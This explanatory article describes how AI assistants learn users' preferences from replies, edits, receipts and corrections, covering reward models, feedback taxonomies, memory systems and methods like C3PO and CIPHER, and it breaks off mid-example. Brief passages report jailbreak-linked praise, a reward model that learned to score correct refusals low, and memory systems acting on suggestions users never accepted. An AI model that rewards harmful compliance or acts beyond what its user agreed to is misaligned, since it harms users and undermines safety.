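# How AI assistants learn a user's likes and dislikes from messages, emails and corrections

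## The evidence and the parts of a system that learns preferences

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, draft messages and, where its user allows it, act in a mailbox, a calendar or a folder of files. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of personalisation as matching a single individual's preferences in both content and style. Few people write those preferences down in advance, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person types, changes and receives. Many of the ideas for doing so come from recommender systems, which suggest films, products or television programmes.

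### One user and four pieces of evidence

Ines, an invented user, is a freelance architect whose assistant can read her email and calendar. She asks it to summarize a planning rule, gets a page of bulleted text, and replies "too long, and drop the bullet points". When the assistant drafts an email to a client about a late drawing, she deletes the greeting and cuts a paragraph of apology to one sentence before sending it. A receipt for two heavy metal concert tickets arrives in her inbox. Finally, she tells the assistant not to disturb her before ten.

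Ines's reply and instruction are explicit feedback, which is a user's deliberate statement of a like, dislike or judgement. Her edit and receipt are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that hints at a preference the user did not set out to state. Ines was just fixing an email and buying tickets. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists ratings and corrections as typical explicit forms, and clicks, skips and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) as typical implicit ones.

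*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that explicit feedback is more informative per item but scarce. Earlier research, cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), suggests that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. The same paper adds that chat produces almost none of the click records that search engines learned from.

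The latent preference, what Ines actually wants, lies behind all four items, and no assistant can observe it. Her behaviour may not even reflect it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. The requests suggest that this person wants answers, but hints would better serve the goal of learning. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that people express in words a stated preference. An assistant that always trusts behaviour is choosing revealed preferences over stated ones.

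Preferences also differ in what they are about. A taste for heavy metal is a content preference, a liking for particular things or subjects. Wanting quiet mornings is an interaction preference, which concerns how a user wants to be helped. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category how an assistant communicates, how much it explains, when it acts alone or contacts the user, and how it asks for missing information. An assistant can finish every task correctly and still tire its user by handling all of these badly. The edit to the client email is harder to classify, because it shows how Ines writes to clients, which may differ from how she wants the assistant to write to her.

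A preference also has a scope, the situations in which it holds. "Too long" is explicit feedback on one summary, but it doesn't show what the user wants elsewhere. Ines may want short answers on her phone and long ones when she is checking a contract. *PairPref* (2026) isolates this problem by keeping a preference and a request fixed and changing only the situation. The preference stays true, but whether it should shape the answer changes. Ines's rule about mornings has the same gap, because it doesn't specify whether it applies on Sundays or to a client whose ceiling has just collapsed.

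How much scope matters for interaction preferences is somewhat unsettled. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between "behavioural" and "topical" preferences, and say the behavioural kind are often stable across tasks. Li and colleagues built four simulated users with 14 interaction preferences each, and 18 of the 56 settings differed between work and private life. But they took those users from television comedies and filled in some gaps themselves, so the figure shows that such differences are plausible but doesn't measure how common they are.

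### A guess and how far to trust it

Writing on implicit feedback in recommender systems goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Oard and Kim. Later work built on the formal treatment in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), which describes a recommender for a digital television service. The only data were records of what each set-top box had tuned to, with no ratings.

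Their central move was to split each observation in two. Let *r* be the number of times a user watched a show, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing and 2 means two full viewings. From *r* they derived a guessed preference *p*, which is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 otherwise, and a confidence in that guess:

*c* = 1 + α*r*

A value of α = 40 worked well in experiments. With that value, a show the user never watched has *p* = 0 and *c* = 1, and a show the user watched twice in full has *p* = 1 and *c* = 81. The system describes each user and each show by a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together to predict *p*. It adjusts the lists to minimize the total of *c* × (*p* − prediction)², plus a penalty against overfitting. An error about the twice-watched show adds 81 times as much to that total as an equal error about the unwatched one.

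Zeros get low confidence because a missing click doesn't necessarily mean dislike. Someone who never watched a programme may hate it, may not know it exists, or may have been out that evening. The system still includes each zero with a small weight, because otherwise it would have only positive evidence and nothing to contrast it with.

Positive evidence can also mislead, because people buy gifts for others and fall asleep in front of the television. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the third show in a row on one channel half weight and the fifth almost none. They also warned against treating a count as a measure of how much someone likes a thing, because a viewer may watch a favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. Repetition only makes it more certain that the person likes it.

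The test used real viewing records from about 300,000 boxes, with four weeks for training and the following week for checking. For each user the system ranked some 17,000 programmes, and the score was the average position of the shows that the user went on to watch, leaving out those already seen in training. Lower is better, and random ordering gives 50%. In versions of the model with lists of 100 numbers, treating the viewing count as strength of preference scored 13.40%. The yes-or-no guess alone scored 10.49%, and adding confidence brought it to 8.56%. (For this test they put a logarithm of *r* into the formula, because recorders left running had pushed some counts into the hundreds.)

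Using less than four weeks of data made predictions worse, and using more added little. Accuracy was about the same for heavy and moderate watchers and dropped only for those with almost no history. Hu and colleagues suspected that the heaviest accounts belonged to whole families, in which case the extra data came from additional people.

Ines's concert receipt is an example of this problem. It supports a low-confidence guess that she likes heavy metal, but one or both tickets may be for a nephew. Messages can mislead in the same way as a gift purchase or a show that plays while the viewer sleeps. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for learning from users' follow-up messages, starts from the fact that a requested change may reflect the next stage of a task, a new topic, a factual correction or a failed revision. Its working hypothesis is that these causes vary from session to session while the user's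 real preference recurs, so pooling many exchanges reveals that preference.

### From choices to scores

Confidence weighting suits counts. Where a person picks between two options, such as two drafts of the same reply, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. It gives each option a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

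P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a three-sentence summary scores 2.1 for Ines and a bulleted page scores 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that she will choose the summary three times in four. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

In practice, developers usually do the calculation in reverse. They record choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If Ines picks the short summary in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting difference in scores is again 1.1. The result is a reward model, which scores how much a response would please a user.

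Small samples make the scores hard to estimate. If Ines has chosen only once, or the same way every time, the best-fitting difference between the scores is infinite, and the developer has to limit them with a penalty or with information about other users. A model with one fixed score per option also cannot represent a preference that depends on the situation. If the fourth comparison was about a contract, Ines was not being inconsistent, but the model can only treat that choice as noise.

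### Observe, interpret, store, apply

A personalising assistant uses these tools in four steps. First, it records the evidence: the reply, the email before and after editing, the receipt and the instruction. Second, it turns each item into a claim about Ines, with a scope and a level of confidence. For example, it might infer from one observation that she probably prefers short prose for work summaries. Third, it stores the claim. Fourth, when a new request arrives, it has to find the claim, judge whether it fits, and apply it.

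Any of these parts can fail while the others work. Li and colleagues distinguish between learning a preference, selecting the right setting at the moment of decision, and applying it in the reply. In their tests with simulated users, models that had learned that the user wanted a terse answer, and had correctly chosen "terse", could still write too much.

The steps form a loop, because the user's reaction to each answer is new evidence. If the assistant shortens its next summary and Ines asks for more detail, the first interpretation was too broad. The loop can also hide mistakes. If the assistant infers that she likes brevity and stops sending long answers, she has no occasion to show that she sometimes wants one.

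Designers can store a user's preference in written notes, in a score function or in the model itself. Written notes, such as "prefers short prose at work", are added to the text that the model receives with a request. A per-user score function ranks candidate answers by how well they should suit that user. A preference stored in the model is held in its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer).

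One advantage of notes is that Ines can read them and delete the mention of the nephew's concert. But a sentence may capture only part of what a user keeps asking for, and *UPSHIFT* gives this as its reason for skipping the written description altogether. Ziems and colleagues argue that training needs a substantial amount of data from each user, takes more computing than notes do, and can overfit to one person's quirks. Every method is weak during the cold start, when a system has little or no evidence about a new user.

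### Average preferences and individual ones

Learning each user's preferences would be unnecessary if one well-made assistant suited everybody. Developers usually build such an assistant by collecting many people's comparisons of responses, fitting a single reward model to all of them, and training the language model to score highly on that reward model. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this method serves an average user who may match no real person.

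Her example is a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. In a Bradley-Terry model of the pooled data, directness scores only about 0.4 higher, but a system that maximizes the score will always be direct, so the 40% never get the answers they prefer. If people also split 60/40 on, for example, length and formality, and the three preferences were independent, only about 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

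There is some evidence that default behaviour fits individuals badly. Li and colleagues tested four language models with no memory of the user. The models' choices matched the user's interaction preferences 49.6% of the time, against 45.2% for random selection. The users were again simulated, and the researchers had deliberately picked distinctive characters, so the default probably fits ordinary people better.

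The best evidence from real people is less favourable to Gârbacea. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, one also tuned to that participant's own ratings, and one given a written description of the participant. On a 100-point scale, the pooled model beat the generic one by 4.33 points, and the individually tuned model beat the generic one by 5.78. So about three quarters of the gain came from training on a varied crowd's ratings, and tuning to the individual added about 1.5 points.

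That result weakens the case for learning individual preferences, but less than it seems to. The participants were having open-ended conversations about topics of their choice, and a pooled model can do well at those by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. Nobody in the study needed an assistant to know when to interrupt them or how to write to their clients. Those preferences can be specific to one person, like Ines's ten o'clock rule, which pooled data wouldn't contain.

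Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence against another objection, that preferences shift too much to be worth learning. In their study, 92% of returning participants agreed that their two-year-old description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and the descriptions were general, so this supports stability in broad outlook more than in particular preferences.

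### Why tests use simulated users

Much of the research on personalisation replaces people with simulated users, language models that play a person with assigned preferences. One reason is that researchers can run many more sessions this way. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSessionCollab*, gave each of 100 simulated users a persona and three interaction preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a response, and ran 10,000 sessions for every assistant they tested. Their study with real people had 19 participants, who did three sessions each. Simulations are also repeatable, so researchers can test two assistants with the same simulated user under the same conditions.

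The other reason for using simulated users is that latent preferences, by definition, can't be observed directly. Nobody can look up what Ines really wants to check the assistant's guess, but experimenters can check guesses about a simulated user because they wrote that user's preferences.

The results depend on how lifelike the simulation is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more cooperative and supplied more information up front. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people. Such a simulator seldom produces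 a curt message like "too long, and drop the bullet points".

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

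Kirk and colleagues again provide the most telling comparison for personalisation. They had GPT-4o play each of their participants. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their combined rankings put the four models in the same order as the people had. They predicted a particular person's favourite correctly 32.3% of the time, or 40.1% when the simulator was given that person's actual conversations. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A simulated test can therefore indicate which of two methods works better overall, but it is much weaker evidence that either has learned a particular person's preferences.

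## What a user's replies and corrections tell the assistant

When Ines writes "too long, and drop the bullet points", she asks for a new summary and criticises the old one. Few follow-up messages judge the previous answer so clearly. If she had written "what about garages?", she might have meant that the summary left something out, or that it was good enough to make her curious. Before an assistant can learn from a message like this, software has to determine whether the message refers to the previous answer, whether it expresses approval or disapproval, and how much the assistant's future behaviour should change.

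### Five kinds of reply

Several later studies borrow a scheme that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) set out in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last response, and they sort it into five classes:

- Rephrasing: the user asks again in other words, as if the first answer had never arrived.
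- Pointing out an error with a correction: "No, I wanted the rule for listed buildings."
- Pointing out an error without a correction: "That's incorrect."
- Asking for clarification: the user requests something that the answer should have contained.
- Praise: "Great, thanks!"

Praise and complaints are explicit feedback. Rephrasing and asking for clarification are implicit, because the user is only trying to get a usable answer.

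The classes also differ in how much they reveal. A correction includes what to change, whereas "that's incorrect" shows only that the answer was wrong. When a user rephrases a request, the assistant answers it twice, and if the second answer is better, the two answers can serve as a preference pair for training. This feedback may not concern taste at all. For example, a user who clarifies that they wanted the rule for listed buildings is correcting a misunderstanding, and the assistant learns little about what they like.

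To see how common such replies are, one of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats between real people and 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Those 77 had 101 pieces of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors pointed out with a correction, 13 pointed out without one, and 9 cases of praise. A second person re-read some of the conversations, and the two agreed moderately well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

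### Why the counts disagree

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, a set of logs from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. They sorted feedback into five classes and call all of them "implicit feedback". Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaints, and 0.60 on the full set of classes. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onward.

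Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used WildChat in *WILDREWARD*, but got very different results. The language model they used labeled about 82% of 10,000 follow-ups as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

Programmers complain more often than that. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands. In sessions with one agent, Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, the figure is 50%.

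| Study | Messages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS conversations | Any of the five classes, at least once | 35% of conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | Second user messages in 34 WildChat conversations | Any of the five classes | 88% of messages |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | An expressed judgement, good or bad | 18% of messages |
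| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions | Corrections, rejections and failure reports | 46% of prompts |

All four studies used messages from real people, so simulation can't explain the spread. Part of the spread arises because some figures count follow-ups and others count conversations. If 18% of follow-ups contain feedback, a conversation with two follow-ups has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.82²) of containing any, assuming the two are independent. The first and third rows of the table may therefore describe much the same behaviour.

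Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so their rate for that part, 43 of 74 second messages, was bound to be high. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34, with an average of about six labelled messages each.

The figures also depend on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but it could just as well be the next step of the job. *UPSHIFT* starts from this ambiguity. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their labels by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the other 14% were related follow-up questions. Counting all of these follow-ups as feedback would raise their total only to about 30%.

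The lower figure, 18%, is the safer assumption when estimating how much evidence one person supplies. At that rate, someone who sends 50 follow-ups has expressed about nine judgements, possibly none of them praise. The rate for programmers is higher, but many of their complaints, such as "the test still fails", are about the code rather than how they like to work.

### How replies get misread

Software also has trouble finding feedback that human readers agree is there. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label every user message in their dataset. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It did better on three-message excerpts that always ended in feedback, where it found 69%. The original method of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which used an older model, flagged 134 passages in the conversations they had annotated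 by hand, but only 58 of them correctly.

Many of the mistakes are debatable. In one conversation, a user said they were interested in how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The software labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question. The newer model that Peng and colleagues used was accurate on clear praise and clear complaints, at least in their small check, so errors on such messages may be becoming less common, but even with a better model it would still be unclear how to classify ambiguous messages.

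Researchers even disagree about whether a related question is a good or bad sign. Don-Yehiya and colleagues class a request for clarification as mild negative feedback, because the user is asking for something that was missing. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as engagement, and so as a weak sign of approval. If Ines asks whether the planning rule covers garages, a system using the first approach would lower its estimate of how well the summary suited her, while one using the second would raise it.

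Praise can also be an unreliable sign of a good response. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each collection, and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. In the examples they read, users tended to thank the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some of the praise in LMSYS was part of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so much of the praise there was probably sincere.

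When a model correctly declines a dangerous request, the user may object, and a naive system then records the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues looked for such cases while building a training set of 186,000 labelled responses, and corrected 572 of the labels, or about 0.3%. They also trained a reward model without those corrections. On a standard benchmark, its accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the model had simply learned to score refusals low.

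### Do the replies improve the answers?

In one of two tests, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint. For one answer it was given only the original request, and for the other it was also given the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the answer informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

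Next, they trained two language models with 7 billion parameters each on such answers, using 20,000 conversations per run. As a control, they trained the same models on fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on answers informed by complaints scored higher than the control in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored lower in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8, against 56.2 for the control. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

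Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the scoring is mostly at fault. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the criticized answers, both with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. A third language model then judged which revision was better. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Further tests suggested that the judge favours changes of style over changes of substance.

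A weakness in this argument is that a language model also decided whether each revision had "resolved the issue", and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human annotators (kappa 0.24). A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers had a model plant errors in good answers and write complaints about them, so they knew what a correct repair looked like, and the automatic verdicts matched the human ones well (kappa 0.81). The larger model repaired 95.6% of these errors with a complaint and 86.3% without one, while the smaller model repaired 77.9% with a complaint and 42.7% without. So replies contain information that a model can use. However, the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't directly overturn the WildBench result.

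Even a vague complaint helped. On a subset of the planted errors, the smaller model fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when given a description of the problem, and 81% when told how to fix it.

The researchers had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question. This would exclude a follow-up asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan, for example, because not everyone who wants a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. The model selected 47.9% of the feedback, and a human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its verdicts. The remaining feedback, about half, either reflects the user's own wishes or contains nothing that would improve the answer for others. A developer who wants one good general model should discard this half, but an assistant that serves one person should look there first for that person's preferences.

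An assistant should not take every reply at face value. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from written criticism, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

### Rephrasing to a voice assistant

Voice assistants relied on rephrased requests as a sign of mistakes long before chatbots were common. Someone who asks a speaker for a song and hears the wrong one usually stops the music and repeats the request, more slowly or with the artist's name, without explaining the mistake.

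In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), Ponnusamy and colleagues at Amazon described how Alexa learned from customers rewording failed requests. Their system treats each phrasing as a point in a chain, which customers move along until they get what they wanted or give up. From the records of many customers, the system estimates which rewording of a failed request is most likely to succeed. When another customer uses the failing phrase, Alexa substitutes that rewording. In live tests with customers, this cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%.

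The method needs no labels, but it needs data from a great many people because a rewording has to recur before the pattern is reliable. It also learns only what most people mean by a phrase. If Ines says "play the new album" and then names a particular metal band, the assistant can't learn from pooled data that she will mean the same band next week. She may also repeat a request only because the assistant misheard her, which is evidence about speech recognition rather than her preferences.

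### Silence and going along

Users often say nothing about an answer, and older data suggest that their silence is not a reliable sign of satisfaction. In a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues use for comparison, annotators found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 pieces of feedback.

Some people stay silent because they don't know that they can object. In interviews with 16 users for *Feedback by Design*, the inexperienced ones commonly abandoned conversations that were going badly. One said "I didn't know it was possible" to give feedback, and others said ChatGPT had never asked them to. Those who did comment mostly reacted to the latest answer and corrected it only enough to move the task forward. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a user's preferences, as is an unwatched programme in a television recommender.

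Going along with a proposal is harder to interpret than silence. Suppose an assistant offers to register a user for the in-person version of a course, and to do the same for future courses. The user answers, "Email me the schedule and the address." This accepts the current booking, more or less, but it doesn't clearly accept a standing rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, call such a reply implicit acceptance, and they measured how often it happens. Among 395 proposals that assistants had made to real users in WildChat, 41.3% met with implicit acceptance, 24.3% got no response of any kind, and just 7.3% got an explicit yes. (Language models did the labelling.)

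They then tested what memory systems make of it. A memory system is software that writes, retrieves and revises notes about a user across conversations. The researchers constructed 40 conversation histories in three versions each, changing only the user's reply to a proposal. In one version the user agreed outright, in another the user went along, and in the third the user changed the subject. No real users took part. The figures below show how often the notes that survived recorded the proposal as a general preference of the user:

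| Memory system | Agreed | Went along | Changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 83% | 22% | 10% |
| MemOS | 57% | 5% | 2% |
| LangMem | 84% | 79% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 35% | 30% |

None of the three systems was close to the 35% average. Mem0 and MemOS mostly stored a preference only after the user had clearly agreed, whereas LangMem stored nearly anything the assistant had suggested. In one history, an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored a note that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested followed the supposed preference without checking.

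The right figure for implicit acceptance isn't obvious, because going along with something once is weak evidence of wanting it again. The figure in the last column should be close to zero. The distinction was also weaker when the assistant had to act. Averaged over the three memory systems and a version with the full conversation, one model carried out the proposed arrangement in 43% of later cases after explicit agreement, 31% after implicit acceptance and 31% after a change of subject.

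Part of the problem is that a note such as "prefers X" doesn't record who suggested X. Chen and colleagues added a ledger that lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, along with a check before any consequential action. They tested matched pairs of cases. In one case the user had accepted a proposal and the assistant had to act, and in the other the user had ignored it and the assistant had to ask first. With LangMem, the share of pairs in which one model got both cases right rose from 21% to 51%.

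### How far a correction reaches

Even an explicit correction such as "too long" may apply to one answer, one kind of task or everything. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) extends this problem to other users. When a user rejects a travel itinerary, the lesson may apply to that session, that user, similar users or everybody, and a system that applies it too broadly can leak one person's preference into other people's assistants.

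An assistant can sort corrections before learning from them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) has a model check whether every fully valid answer to the original task would have to meet the user's demand. If so, the demand repairs a fault. Otherwise, it is a detail that this user added. The model is told not to treat the user's request as evidence that the task required it. By this test, "you left out the deadline for appeals" repairs a fault in Ines's summary, and "drop the bullet points" adds a detail. *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections by how long they should last. It keeps those that apply in the long term or in a particular kind of situation, and creates no lasting note for those that concern only the current task.

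Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tried instead to train the scope into the model. Their method, C3PO, starts from a single sentence of feedback, and one of their examples is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request that are related to the feedback and writes requests to which it applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
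2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which look similar but fall outside the scope, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"
4. The model answers all of these requests in its usual way. For those within the scope, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, which gives a pair of answers with a known winner.
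5. Training pushes the model towards the revised answers within the scope, and towards its own original answers everywhere else.

The quantity that training minimizes has one term for each group of requests:

*L* = *L*(prefer the revision, in scope) + λ₁*L*(keep the original, unrelated) + λ₂*L*(keep the original, near misses)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the method protects existing behaviour. The first term is a version of the Bradley-Terry model known as direct preference optimization. It needs no separate reward model, because an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the revised answer and halved that of the original. The scores are then log 2 and log ½, which differ by 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8. The loss for this pair is −log 0.8, or 0.22, down from 0.69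 at the start, when both scores were zero. The other two terms are ordinary training on example answers, which here are the model's own earlier responses.

The test used a 7-billion-parameter model called Mistral and 100 pieces of feedback, half from the researchers and half from GPT-4. No outside users took part. Fixed rules scored the feedback that was easy to check, such as limits on length, and GPT-4 scored the rest. In the table, 0 means that the model behaved as before, and 1 means that its answers followed the feedback much more closely. In the last column, 1 means that its answers changed as much as possible in either direction.

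| Method | Change where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change where it doesn't (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model followed feedback best when the feedback was in the prompt, but it also applied it to requests where it didn't belong, even though the prompt told it to be selective. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback was relevant reduced this misapplication, but also removed much of the benefit. C3PO prevented most of the misapplication, with some loss of benefit.

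The user has to supply only one sentence, so the method suits someone who has just started using an assistant. But it takes much more computation, because each piece of feedback needs its own training run and 960 requests of each kind for which the responses should stay unchanged. Stephan and colleagues found that they could train two pieces of feedback separately and add the resulting changes to the model's weights with almost no loss. However, they tried this with only ten pairs, and a year of Ines's corrections might produce hundreds of pieces of feedback.

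Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that judging how widely a preference applies from the prompt alone is still hard for current models, despite their great improvement since 2024. In one constructed history, a user agreed to video for future calls, but "for calls with Leah only". All four models, each with the full conversation in view, correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking. Across the whole benchmark, no combination of model and memory system handled both requests in such a pair correctly more than 43% of the time.

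More recent work has moved away from retraining for each correction. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a correction into a written rule that states the behaviour, its scope, and any conditions and exceptions. If the meaning or scope stays unclear, the rule remains inactive. Where possible, the system also prepares a check to run on later work and sends the work back for revision when the check fails.

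One study examined two months of a real user's work with coding agents and found 142 cases of an agent doing something the user had corrected. These cases were the basis for 19 tasks with 29 preferences to respect. Six models met 31.6% of the preferences without any rules and 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt. Showing the models only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%), but adding explicit conditions and checks raised the figure to 70.1%.

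In the main experiments, three simulated users gave corrections during a first set of tasks and none during a second. On one of the two benchmarks, which had only eight scenarios to learn from, the model GPT-5.6 Luna broke an applicable preference in 34.7% of cases with TellOnce and in 73.6% with the best competing memory system. Again, selecting the relevant rules by itself contributed only 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points across models and benchmarks.

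The score in these experiments counts preferences that the assistant broke where they applied, but it doesn't separately count rules that the assistant followed where they didn't belong. C3PO was meant to prevent that second error, which [memory systems can also make](#) when they apply a stored preference too widely. The results therefore don't show that scope hardly matters.

An assistant could also ask Ines, "Shorter for all summaries, or just this one?" Answering would take her a second, and it would tell the assistant what it can't work out from "too long" alone. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask its user for clarification in about 3% of turns.

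## Learning from edits to drafts and choices about email

When a user says a draft is "too long", the assistant has to guess which parts to cut. An edit removes much of that guesswork. If Ines deletes the greeting from a drafted client email and shortens the apology, the assistant can compare its draft with her version, which was written for the same client and purpose.

Each edit also supplies a comparison for a Bradley-Terry model, with the version the user sent preferred over the draft. Developers can train a model on such pairs, train it to reproduce the edited text, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several methods of this kind, finds that none is always best, and gets the best results in two domains by combining them.

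An edit doesn't include the user's reason for making it. Ines may have deleted the greeting because she dislikes greetings in general, or because it was her fourth message to the client that day. Methods that learn from edits differ mainly in how they infer the reason.

### Counting the changes

The usual measure of an edit is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers usually count in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If every word is one token, turning "We are very sorry for the long delay" into "We are sorry for this delay" takes two deletions ("very" and "long") and one substitution ("this" for "the"), a distance of three.

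Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, made this count the quantity to minimize. In round *t* the assistant writes a draft *y*ₜ and the user turns it into *y*′ₜ. Over *T* rounds, the total cost is

cost = Δ(*y*₁, *y*′₁) + Δ(*y*₂, *y*′₂) + … + Δ(*y*_T, *y*′_T)

where Δ is the edit distance. An untouched draft costs nothing. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a latent preference drives the edits, that words can describe it, and that it may change with the situation. An assistant that guessed it correctly would need very little correcting.

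The count is a rough measure of effort. Deleting a 40-word paragraph takes a second and adds at least 40 to the count, whereas correcting a date may add only 1 but require a phone call.

### One round of CIPHER

CIPHER is the algorithm that Gao and colleagues built for this framework. It leaves the language model unchanged, partly because training a separate model for every user can undo the safety testing that came before release. Instead it keeps a growing list of short written preferences, each with a record of the situation it came from. One round of Ines's correspondence, with invented numbers, would go like this:

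1. Encode the request. Ines asks for an email telling a client that a drawing will be a week late. A small model turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts.
2. Retrieve. The program checks how closely this vector points in the same direction as those of past requests (their cosine similarity) and takes the preferences stored with the *k* closest. With *k* = 3, these might be "brief and direct" from an email about a late permit, "direct, short sentences" from one about a postponed site visit, and "polite, brief" from an invoice reminder.
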